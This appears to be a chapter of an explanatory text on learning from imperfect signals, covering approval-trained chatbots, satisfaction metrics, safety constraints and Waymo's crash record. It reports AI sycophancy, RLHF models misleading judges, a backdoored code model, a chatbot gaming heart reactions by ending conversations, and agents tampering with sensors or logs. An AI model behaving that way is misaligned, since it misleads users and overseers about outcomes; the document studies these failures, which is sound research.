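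Such an assistant will often reveal bad news. In one example, it tries to install CUDA on a machine where logging is off, and succeeds half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if not. Without a log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so the person doesn't run it and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on, the person runs the experiment only if the installation succeeded, and gets 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging on. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to hide anything if the person responds optimally.

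An assistant that knows more than the person may need to interfere with what the person sees. Suppose the person is choosing from a list of CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the other software. If the assistant can't send a message, the best it can do is remove the incompatible versions from the list. The shorter list contains less information for someone who doesn't know why versions are missing, but more for someone who knows the assistant's policy, because every version on it will work. Emmons and colleagues prove that, when interference is judged using the whole policy in this way, some optimal pair of policies always avoids it. A free and reliable message from the assistant would also remove the need to edit the list, though real messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them.

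Another motive for misleading a person is to learn what they want. Suppose both computers on offer are built for ordinary processors, and an assistant needs to know whether the person prefers that kind or computers built for graphics chips. If it mislabels one of the two as built for graphics chips, it can learn the preference from the person's choice. This motive disappears if the person can state the preference and the assistant can reply.

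The last motive comes from human error. Suppose one of two settings for a command is useless and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary identifies only the better setting, which is worth 4 on average. If the person chooses by the formula σ with β = 1, they average 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because with the manual they make many mistakes when the difference is only 1.

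In these examples the assistant wants exactly what the person wants, so hiding information isn't proof of a bad objective. A person who finds versions missing from a list has to work out whether the assistant was helping or covering something up. If they know the assistant's policy, they can still form accurate beliefs about the world, though less certain ones. Without that knowledge, they are in the same position as the judge of the CUDA log.

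### Asking the model what it knows

The agent often has better information than the judge. In 2021, Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed using this information, an approach they called *eliciting latent knowledge*. A model that predicts what a camera will show next may have to keep track of things the camera can't see. For example, to predict the picture after someone lifts the rug, it needs an internal record of the dirt. If the judge could ask about the dirt and get an honest answer, the judge's comparison would be closer to one made with full observation, and the learner would no longer have to account for what the judge believes.

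Training the model to answer is difficult because people can mark its answers only on questions they can check themselves. On those questions, a model that answers from its own record gives the same answers as one that predicts what a person watching the video would conclude. The two differ only when the person is wrong, which is when the judge needs help. The model's internal record may also contain nothing that corresponds neatly to "dirt", so somebody would have to translate between its concepts and the judge's.

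In 2024, Lang and colleagues described the problem as unsolved. They mentioned a less ambitious alternative that combines many judgements based on partial records, which take little work, with a few based on full inspection, which take more.

An experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests how hard elicitation may be. They trained a probe to detect wrong programs from the internal activity of a model that had learned through ordinary RLHF to mislead people. The probe did little better than guessing. Earlier researchers had used a similar probe on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when its input contained a trigger, and that probe scored 99.3% at separating good code from bad, where guessing scores 50%. The RLHF model may have held the information in a form that the probe couldn't read, or it may never have represented its programs as wrong, in which case there was no knowledge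 to elicit.

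## User satisfaction estimated from behaviour and surveys

A company that runs a video app or a chatbot wants its users to be satisfied. As Li, Kiseleva and colleagues (2020) put it in *Optimizing Interactive Systems via Data-Driven Objectives*, "only the user can observe their own experience", and most users never report it. The company therefore estimates their satisfaction from records of what they click, how long they stay and whether they come back.

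### What each signal measures

Clicks are the most plentiful signal, since every recommendation shown is either clicked or not. They are also the weakest evidence of satisfaction, because users click before they watch the video. A click shows only that the title and thumbnail looked promising.

Watch time and dwell time on a page are recorded for every view and come from people who have seen at least some of the content, but they also depend on how long the content is and how much free time the viewer has. Long use can even accompany harm. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the chats of heavy chatbot users, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued more than twice as long on average as after other messages. Training a chatbot to prolong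 conversations could therefore teach it to express romantic interest.

Likes, hearts and thumbs-up express an opinion, but people rarely give them. Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022) note in *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* that people use such signals to convey anything from satisfaction to active dislike. For example, one person may forward a video to recommend it and another to make fun of it.

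Companies can use surveys to ask users directly how satisfied they are. But surveys interrupt people, so companies send few of them, and the people who answer may differ from those who don't.

Retention, meaning whether users come back, can be measured for every user and reflects their experience of the whole service. However, it is known only days or weeks later, and it gives a single figure for several hundred recommendations. People also return out of habit or because their friends use the service, so it is hard to say whether retention or a survey is the better measure of satisfaction.

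### Training on rare survey answers

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to address this problem at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. Below some videos, the app asks "Are you satisfied with this video?", and the user can tap "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain". The question appears on about 0.5% of views, and users answer it less than 2% of the time. A million views therefore produce about 5,000 questions and fewer than 100 answers.

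The app asks its question only after the user has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video. The answer therefore concerns something the user has seen, but the survey leaves out everyone who swiped away at once, many of whom were presumably dissatisfied.

Earlier systems fitted a separate model to the survey answers and used it to predict answers for the views that had none. Li and colleagues wanted the ranking model itself to learn from new answers as they arrive. Clicks and watch times far outnumber the answers and could outweigh them in training, so the researchers' method, EASQ, gives the answers their own path through the model.

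The main part of the model turns information about a user and a video into a list of numbers, h. An add-on with few parameters produces a correction, h′. The behaviour path and the survey path both use h and h′. Training on behaviour never changes the add-on, and the main part stays fixed when the model trains on the survey path's own predictions.

The survey path learns from pairs of videos. If a user's answers put video i above video j, its loss is

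−log σ(sᵢ − sⱼ),

where s is the path's score for a video and σ is the same function as in preference comparison. The loss is small when the path scores i well above j. An additional loss, adapted from direct preference optimisation, carries these preferences over to the behaviour path. It falls as the behaviour path separates the two videos by a wider margin than the survey path does. The app then ranks all videos by the behaviour path's score, so answers from fewer than one view in 10,000 influence every recommendation.

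The researchers tested EASQ for seven days on 5.1% of the traffic in two parts of the app. The table shows the changes relative to the existing system.

| Measure | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Videos forwarded | +2.18% | +2.05% |
| Seven-day retention | +0.04% | +0.04% |

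The questionnaire answers improved, but the same questionnaire supplied both the training data and the test, so any bias in who responds affects both. Li and colleagues interpret the increase in watch time as sustained value for users, but seven days is too short to establish that. Since every measure improved, the test also doesn't show which one to trust when they conflict.

### Learning what a reaction means

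Some systems have no survey answers. In *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021) consider a smart speaker that must learn how a particular user shows pleasure or annoyance. In each round, the speaker receives a request x, chooses a response a from K options, and records the user's reaction y. The reward r is 1 if the response was right and 0 if it wasn't, but the speaker never observes it. The speaker has to learn both a policy π and a *decoder* ψ, which estimates the reward by giving each reaction a score between 0 and 1.

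Xie and colleagues maximise the difference between the policy's average decoded reward and that of a policy that responds at random. If they maximised the decoded reward alone, a decoder that scores every reaction as 1 would get a perfect result. Using the difference, that decoder gets zero.

They also assume that the reaction depends only on the reward. Once we know whether the response was right, the request and the response tell us nothing more about how the user will react. Let m₁ be the average decoder score after right responses and m₀ the average after wrong ones. Under the assumption, these averages are the same for every policy. If V(π) is the share of right responses under policy π, its average decoded reward is V(π)m₁ + (1 − V(π))m₀. Subtracting the same expression for the random policy gives

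(V(π) − V(random)) × (m₁ − m₀).

A policy with more right responses therefore gets a higher value under any decoder whose m₁ is greater than m₀, even though nobody has observed a reward.

The product is also positive if both factors are negative, which happens when a policy does worse than random and the decoder mistakes annoyance for pleasure. Suppose the speaker has ten possible responses and only one is right. A perfect policy with a perfect decoder gets (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9. A policy that is always wrong, with a decoder that reverses the two reactions, gets (0 − 0.1) × (−1) = 0.1, so the speaker learns the right pair. With only two possible responses, both pairs get 0.5, so the speaker can't use the product to distinguish pleasing the user from annoying them. The method therefore needs random responses to be wrong most of the time. Its proven regret bound grows as T^(2/3) over T rounds,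 the same rate as in the "hard" games of partial monitoring.

The independence assumption often fails for recommendations. A viewer might forward funny videos but watch excellent documentaries without reacting. The reaction then depends on the type of video as well as on satisfaction, and a decoder that treats forwarding as satisfaction will favour comedy. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) lets the reaction depend on the action too, but still assumes that the context does not affect the reaction once the action and satisfaction are fixed. Maghakian and colleagues learn different reward functions for different users, because people express satisfaction in different ways. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (2026) extends the approach to tasks with several steps if the reward comes at the end.

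Chatbot users often react in words, which are easier to interpret. *WildReward* (2026) trains a reward model on grades from 1 to 5 for users' follow-up messages. "That's helpful — can we apply it to drones?" earns a 4, while "Okay, next question" is neutral and normally earns a 3. When a message is unclear, the grader may judge the chatbot's answer instead, giving a 4 for a good one or a 1 for a poor one. Some grades therefore reflect the grader's opinion of the answer rather than the user's.

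### Predicting sixty days of listening

Spotify, the audio streaming service, wants to recommend podcasts that people will keep listening to. Its measure of *60-day return days* counts the days on which someone comes back to a podcast in the 60 days after first playing it. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, describe a system that ranks podcasts by

Pr(user starts it | user sees it) × E[days of listening | user starts it],

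where the days of listening are the return days plus the first day. Suppose 10% of the people who see podcast A start it, and they listen on 3 days on average. Only 4% start podcast B, but they listen on 12 days. A scores 0.30 and B scores 0.48, so the system recommends B, although A gets more clicks.

The number of listening days takes 60 days to observe, so the system starts with no data on how long people will stay with a new podcast. Each listener's record is a string of 60 ones and zeros that fills in one day at a time, so some evidence arrives daily. The researchers use data from older podcasts to estimate the average record and how strongly listening on one day predicts listening on another. These estimates form the starting belief about a new podcast, which the algorithm updates every day.

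They also prove a bound on the algorithm's regret that depends on V, the information that the partial records add about a podcast's average reward beyond what the complete records provide. In the simplest case, the bound is proportional to e^(−V), so each unit of information reduces it by 63%.

In simulations with real listening data from 200 podcasts, the algorithm did only slightly worse than one that could see all 60 days immediately. An algorithm that looked only at whether people came back the next day was the only one whose regret didn't level off. Without the estimates from older podcasts, the algorithm did about as badly as one that waited 60 days for every result. It therefore relies on new podcasts behaving like old ones, which is the comparability condition of the surrogate index.

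Over two months in the live app, Spotify compared a version that used partial records with one that also used the 60-day measure but had to wait for complete records. With partial records, return days per recommendation seen rose by more than 50% for recently released podcasts. For all podcasts they rose by more than 10%, while the number of podcasts that people started fell slightly. Unlike the algorithm in the proofs, the live version didn't recommend podcasts just to learn about them.

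### When early results mislead

Most companies experiment with a change for a few weeks before deciding whether to keep it. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report on a workshop where 26 experts from online platforms and universities discussed how well this works. Most participants thought that changes rarely help in the short run and harm in the long run, or the reverse. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The participants also found it hard to improve on the simplest predictor of a long-run effect, the short-run effect on the same metric.

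Reversals do occur when a change affects the quality of content, as in these three cases.

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed ranking penalties for clickbait and similar content | Impressions up about 0.4% after a month | Activity lower after two years |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent higher after a year |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher after three months |

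The participants named two other situations where reversals are more common. Games can raise revenue by charging players more aggressively, then lose it when players leave. Price experiments can mislead if customers book far in advance.

The 95% figure is encouraging, but at that rate, longer tests would still change 500 decisions a year at a company that runs 10,000 experiments annually. Public evidence is also scarce and selective, because teams usually stop experiments with very large effects early. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash and found that the relation between early and late outcomes varied, contrary to the assumptions of the surrogate index.

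A metric can also stop being useful once a team tries to raise it. One workshop participant gave the example that engagement on day 7 might predict engagement on day 60 in past experiments. A team could raise day-7 engagement by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but it would then no longer predict day-60 engagement.

The long-run outcomes in this research are mostly activity and retention, so an early metric that predicts them perfectly may still measure satisfaction poorly.

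### Chatbots trained on approval

Meta has trained a chatbot on Love Reactions, the heart emoji that people can attach to a message from Meta AI (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). Only about 0.1% of messages get one. The researchers chose hearts because they are clearly positive, there are enough of them across the whole service, and they are associated with retention. When the share of a new user's messages that got a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active 8 to 14 days after starting were 8% higher. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher.

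The association may not be causal, since enthusiastic users may both give more hearts and stay longer. Even if it is causal, ten percentage points is a hundred times the average rate of hearts.

The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts from a million examples, then combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the hearts model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. The researchers then trained three new versions with different weights on the hearts model and compared them in tests with real users.

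| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

A 28% increase moves the rate of hearts from 0.1% to 0.128%. If the association with retention were causal and held for such small changes, this would raise the odds of retention by only about 0.02%.

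Han and colleagues trained a chatbot to earn hearts from users, partly because hearts correlated with retention, but the training taught it to close conversations. People often give a heart to end a conversation warmly, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The more heavily optimised of the two versions sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had not finished, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The chatbot's tone also became more cheerful, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The hearts model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones and sometimes penalised justified refusals.

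OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. The update had made the model *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

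The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also says user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-based reward.

The same kind of feedback helped the update pass its tests, because users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and chose to rely on the users. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI later promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when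 the metrics look good.

### Approval and later judgement

Several later studies have examined whether people approve of answers that serve them badly. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model different instructions and had about 400 people either discuss policy questions with it or get its feedback on emails they had written. The version that put accuracy ahead of agreement was right 81.9% of the time on a test where a simulated user kept challenging its answers, compared with 59.6% for the model without special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version. Yet participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than any other version.

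The sycophantic versions didn't get significantly better ratings than the ordinary model, which was already quite agreeable. The version people used also had no detectable effect on the quality of their finished emails. The study therefore shows that people can give more accurate versions lower satisfaction ratings, but not that those who preferred less accurate versions produced worse work.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than other answers. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot. When asked which they would like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. These people were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than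 people who chose another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to act against those values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got more thumbs-up than average. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues suggest that training on short-term approval may encourage such conversations, but acknowledge that people may have a lasting wish to defer to the chatbot. They could analyse only single transcripts, so they couldn't check whether the people who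 gave a thumbs-up later changed their minds.

In *RLHS* (2025), people decided whether to buy something on a chatbot's advice, rated the chatbot, learned how the purchase would have turned out, and rated it again. When the chatbot had been trained on immediate feedback, its ratings fell sharply once people knew the outcome, which is an example of deceptive inflation. Training on feedback from judges who were shown information about outcomes reduced this inflation and led to higher final ratings.

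Some features make a chatbot more appealing without leading to regret. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed people over several sessions with chatbots that did or didn't adapt to them. Those with personalised chatbots reported no more regret than the others about what they had shared or decided.

### Behaviour or stated judgement

Li, Kiseleva and colleagues argue for relying on behaviour. They assume that people act, roughly, to get the most value from a system and keep using it while it provides some. A designer can then use inverse reinforcement learning to infer the objective from ordinary records and improve the system without asking anyone for a rating. These records cover every user, and people's statements can be a poor guide to their choices. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people asked what they want from AI mentioned truthfulness more than any other value, but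 participants in Naveed and Fain's own study gave the more accurate assistant lower ratings.

Continued use is doubtful evidence of satisfaction, however. A person may keep searching because the results are interesting or because none of them answers the question. When Bing deliberately worsened its search results, people at first put more effort into refining their queries and only gradually came back less often.

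A product can also create the behaviour its owner counts as evidence of satisfaction. In experiments described in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their feelings with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. They made that choice straight after the conversation, so the effect may have been brief. If it lasts, a high return rate will partly measure a preference the product created.

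Stated preferences are also hard to use. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes a daily newsletter that the researchers built, whose subscribers rate their interest in 14 topics. A subscriber may report a strong interest in politics but click mainly on sport. The researchers found no clear way to weight the two signals, and few standard measures of whether recommendations respect what people asked for. They still evaluate the recommendations largely by reading them.

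The timing of the evidence seems to matter more than whether it consists of words or actions. Thumbs-up ratings, which are stated judgements, helped to mislead OpenAI. Facebook's clickbait figures measured behaviour, and they were misleading after a month but more accurate after two years. In both cases the early signal came from people who had not yet experienced the consequences. When an early signal conflicts with what people do or say after experiencing the result, the later evidence deserves more weight. But people can't judge a consequence they never discover. Someone who believes a chatbot's false answer and never learns the truth may stay satisfied indefinitely, so somebody else has to check the answers for accuracy.

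Late judgements are also expensive to collect. Suppose half of a service's users would say, a month later, that they were glad of the time they spent on it. To detect a change of two percentage points reliably, the company would need answers from about 10,000 people in each of two groups, or nearly 160,000 in each to detect a change of half a point. Late surveys can therefore reveal a large error in the everyday metrics, but few companies could use them to judge every small change.

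## Safety when hazards are hidden and accidents are rare

Safety is harder to observe than satisfaction. A forklift that cannot see behind the shelving may take a blind corner too fast thousands of times before someone is standing there, and until then its accident log looks the same as that of a forklift that slows down. A company that needs more data on satisfaction can send out more surveys, but causing accidents to get more data on safety would be unethical. Designers instead calculate the risk from a model, learn from safety labels that people provide, or count events that are milder and more common than the harm itself.

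### Limits on the probability of harm

A designer could give an injury a large negative reward, but would then have to decide how many delivered parcels an injury is worth. A *chance constraint* limits the probability of harm instead. If F is the set of unsafe states and hₜ is the history of actions and observations up to step t, the constraint is

Pr(sₜ ∈ F | hₜ) ≤ δ,

where δ is a small number such as 0.5%. The controller can check the constraint by adding up its belief in the unsafe states. *ConstrainedZero* (2024) uses this fact to turn planning under a chance constraint into a problem about beliefs. The controller predicts where each action would lead, rejects those that carry too much risk, and chooses the best of the rest.

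Suppose there is a 2% chance that someone is behind the shelving. The forklift has a motion detector that notices a person 90% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nobody is there. If the detector stays silent, the chance that someone is there falls to

(0.02 × 0.1) / (0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98 × 0.95) ≈ 0.21%.

This chance is below the 0.5% limit, so the forklift may turn the corner. After an alarm the chance is 27%, so the forklift has to stop.

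Limiting the risk of each decision still lets risk build up over time. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) shows that a controller that keeps to the limit δ after each of M measurements stays safe throughout with probability at least (1 − δ)^M. With δ = 0.5% and 200 corners in a shift, the guaranteed chance of a shift without a violation is only 37%. Raising it to 99% would require lowering δ to about 0.005%. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021) instead limits the total probability of a collision over the plan. The controller can then accept most of the risk at one unavoidable crossing and very little elsewhere.

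A chance constraint also treats a scratch and a crushed foot alike if both count as unsafe. *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty* (Enwerem, Baras and Belta, 2026) uses *conditional value-at-risk*, the average over a chosen share of the worst cases. Suppose a robot arm estimates that a movement would clear a wall by 2 cm in 96 of 100 equally likely cases and overlap it by 5 cm in the other four. The movement satisfies a chance constraint of 5%. But the average overlap in the worst five cases is (4 × 5 − 2)/5 = 3.6 cm, so a rule that caps this average at zero forbids the movement.

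The researchers tested their controller on a simulated arm that had to push an object into a partly filled slot without knowing exactly where the slot was. With a strict setting, it succeeded in 82% of trials and never broke the contact limits. A version that gave little weight to the worst cases succeeded in 55%, and a controller with an ordinary chance constraint succeeded in 50%. Both hit things they shouldn't have. The comparison with the ordinary controller doesn't isolate the effect of the new measure, because that controller relied on a single best estimate of the slot's position instead of a full belief over possible positions.

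### When the belief is wrong

The forklift's calculation depends on its estimate of how often the detector notices people. If the detector notices just 60% of people in a dim aisle, the chance that someone is there when it stays silent is 0.85%, not the 0.21% the forklift calculates. The forklift then breaks its limit at every such corner while calculating that the risk is well below it.

One source of this error is that designers estimate a sensor's accuracy from a limited number of labelled examples. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) replaces each estimate with a confidence interval and tracks a set of beliefs that covers every accuracy within the interval. A *shield*, a program that blocks unsafe actions, then allows an action only if it is safe enough under all of those beliefs.

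More testing of the forklift's detector makes the forklift more useful as well as safer. If the detector noticed 18 out of 20 people in tests, its estimated detection rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval reaches down to about 68%. At a 68% detection rate, the chance that someone is there when the detector reports no one is 0.68%, so the shield stops the forklift. If the detector noticed 90 out of 100 people, the estimate is still 90%, but the interval reaches down only to 82%. The chance that it missed someone is then at most 0.38%, so the shield lets the forklift continue.

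The guarantee holds only if the true accuracy lies inside the interval, and tests in a bright aisle are weak evidence of accuracy in a dim one. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) points out that a wrong model can still keep a system safe if it errs towards pessimism. A forklift programmed to assume that its detector noticed only half of all people would rightly stop in the dim aisle, but it would also stop at every other corner. Scarbro and Mangal found that an earlier shield, which considers which states are possible but not how likely they are, can similarly be too cautious to use, since there might always be somebody behind the shelving. Their own method avoids this problem, but the version with the full guarantee was too slow for their largest test problems.

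### Learning what counts as unsafe

So far the designer has known which states are unsafe. When people can recognise unsafe behaviour but can't write down a rule for it, an agent can learn a *cost function* from their labels. The usual framework is the *constrained Markov decision process*, in which each step has a cost c as well as a reward r. The agent looks for the policy that maximises

E[Σₜ γ^t rₜ] subject to E[Σₜ γ^t cₜ] ≤ d,

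where d is the most cost the designer will accept. A common method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, and raises the weight λ for as long as the agent exceeds the threshold.

This method needs a cost for every step, but a safety officer who reviews recordings of the forklift may only mark some whole shifts as safe or unsafe. *TraCeS* (2025) learns a score for each step from labels on whole runs, by treating a run's safety as the product of its steps' scores. Suppose each run is a shift, and the officer marks half of the shifts with one fast turn at a blind corner as unsafe and all other shifts as safe. The scores that fit best are 0.5 for the fast turn and 1 for everything else, so the model identifies the dangerous action without the officer pointing it out. But if the forklift always braked hard after a fast turn, the labels could not show which of the two was dangerous.

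*TraCeS* has to ask people for new labels during training, whereas *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) works from a fixed set of recordings and spreads the cost of each run over its steps. If each run's total stays the same, the same policies meet the threshold and the best value of λ doesn't change, because a policy's expected cost is an average of those totals. Sometimes people can't say how much cost is acceptable either, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) learns the threshold d along with the cost function.

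None of these methods can learn about a danger that is missing from the labels. If one shift in 1,000 involves a violation and the officer reviews 1,000 shifts at random, the officer has a 37% chance of seeing no violations. In that case, a cost function fitted to the labels would be zero everywhere, and the agent would treat every action as safe. The officer can do better by choosing shifts that look risky, but needs some idea of what risk looks like. An agent that is pessimistic about unseen rewards would avoid the error, but would refuse many harmless actions.

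### Accidents that have not happened

People who test a finished system face the same shortage. If each of n independent trials has a probability p of an accident, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n, which is roughly e^(−pn) and falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So after n trials without an accident, we can be 95% confident that the accident rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

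According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), human drivers in the United States have had about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles since 2014. To show that a driverless car causes fewer than one death per 100 million miles, its maker needs about 300 million test miles without a death, and any death during the test raises the number of miles needed.

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed |
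|---|---|
| 0 | 300 million |
| 1 | 474 million |
| 2 | 630 million |

A car can be much safer than the limit requires and still easily fail the shortest test, which is to drive 300 million miles without a death. If its true death rate is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of passing. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, roughly 100 million of them in the previous six months. It still doesn't report a separate comparison for deaths, because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. At roughly 100 million miles every six months, a new version of the software would need about a year and a half to cover 300 million miles, and Waymo would probably have replaced it by then.

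### Near misses

Near misses are much more common than crashes, so they can provide evidence sooner. One way to measure them is *time to impact*, the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car 30 metres behind another and gaining on it by 10 metres per second has a time to impact of three seconds. The car's sensors can measure this, so a designer can reward the car for keeping it high.

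In *Separating Skills from Preference*, Shapiro and Langley (2002) gave several agents the same plan for driving a simulated car on a three-lane freeway, but different rewards. The "safe" driver lost reward for short times to impact with the cars ahead and behind. The "airport" driver lost reward for departing from its target speed. The "goldfish" driver, imagined as carrying a fishbowl, lost reward for changing speed or lane. A "reckless" driver earned reward for near misses.

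Shapiro and Gervasio report that the safe driver learned to keep the longest following distance. Its reward didn't include speed, but it also strayed furthest from its target speed, apparently because it slowed down or sped up to avoid other cars. The goldfish driver kept the shortest distance, since a driver that avoids braking tends to creep up on the car in front.

Time to impact doesn't directly penalise tailgating. If two cars travel a metre apart at the same speed, the gap isn't closing, so the measure shows no danger. The safe driver kept its distance because it was learning to maximise long-term reward, and a small gap leads to a large penalty as soon as the car in front slows down. A developer who only checked a log for short times to impact might miss the tailgating until the car in front braked.

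The experiment shows that a near-miss reward can change how an agent drives, but not that it prevents crashes. The shared plan included an emergency brake that took over when a collision with the car in front was imminent and instantly slowed the agent's car enough to avoid it, so even the reckless driver could not hit that car. A developer can use near misses to measure safety only if they meet the conditions for a good surrogate, including a relation to crashes that stays stable when the driver changes.

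### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's data offer a partial check on whether minor crashes predict serious ones. Sataua (2026), in the *Fortune* article *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that by the company's own analysis, its cars were in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. Waymo's figures imply about 183 such crashes, compared with about 1,024 for human drivers. They also imply three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 for human drivers.

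Among the human drivers, about one injury crash in 18 was serious. Applying that ratio to Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have predicted ten serious ones, over three times the actual number. The ratio overestimated the danger here, but it might underestimate the danger of a different machine that has few minor crashes and a larger share of serious ones. Near misses are further removed from injury, so their relation to serious crashes could change even more.

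The 82% figure is strong evidence about injuries on city streets. The comparison covers the same areas and gives more weight to the places where Waymo drives most. It raises the human figure to account for the 32% of injury crashes thought to go unreported to the police, but the reduction would still be about 74% without that adjustment. Outside evidence also supports this finding. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* describes an independent study of roughly 50 million miles that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles that found 92% fewer bodily injury claims, and 90% fewer when the comparison was with recent car models.

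An average over all crashes can hide weaknesses, though. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. The analysis also pools many versions of the software, and Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher, told Sataua that today's cars may differ from those that drove many of the miles. The analysis leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little for a comparison.

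On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, another tried to drive round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the regulator's reason, "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones". Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. It also paused its driverless freeway rides in other states.

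Waymo had already recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June after 13 incidents in April and May, Curry (2026) reports in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. In some of these incidents the software had prioritised avoiding other hazards, and in others it had failed to recognise the construction zone, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. A chance constraint can't prevent the second kind of error, because a car that doesn't recognise a closure calculates a low risk of entering one.

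The incursions don't contradict the 82% figure, which covers different roads and counts only crashes that injured someone. A few incursions were enough to show that the fault existed and that the corrections had not removed it, which no injury count could have shown so early. But we can't calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly, and they don't show whether human drivers do better. Three cars entering one closure also can't be counted as three independent failures, because they may all have made the same mistake about the same cones.

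Testing the cars on road closures would take far less driving than waiting for injuries. By the rule of three, 3,000 varied closures without an error would show with 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than one in 1,000. Waymo could stage many of these, and it already runs closed-course trials when it expands (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). But a staged closure may lack whatever confused the cars on Highway 101, and testers can only stage hazards they have thought of.

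## When the agent can change the signal instead of the outcome

Suppose a driving program loses reward whenever its log records that the car entered a road closure. The program can get more reward by staying out of closures or, if it has access to the log, by deleting entries. Deleting entries is *tampering*, which means changing the signal that measures an objective without changing the outcome. The heating controller tampered when it opened the vent beside its sensor, and so did the robots that moved a camera until a success detector registered success.

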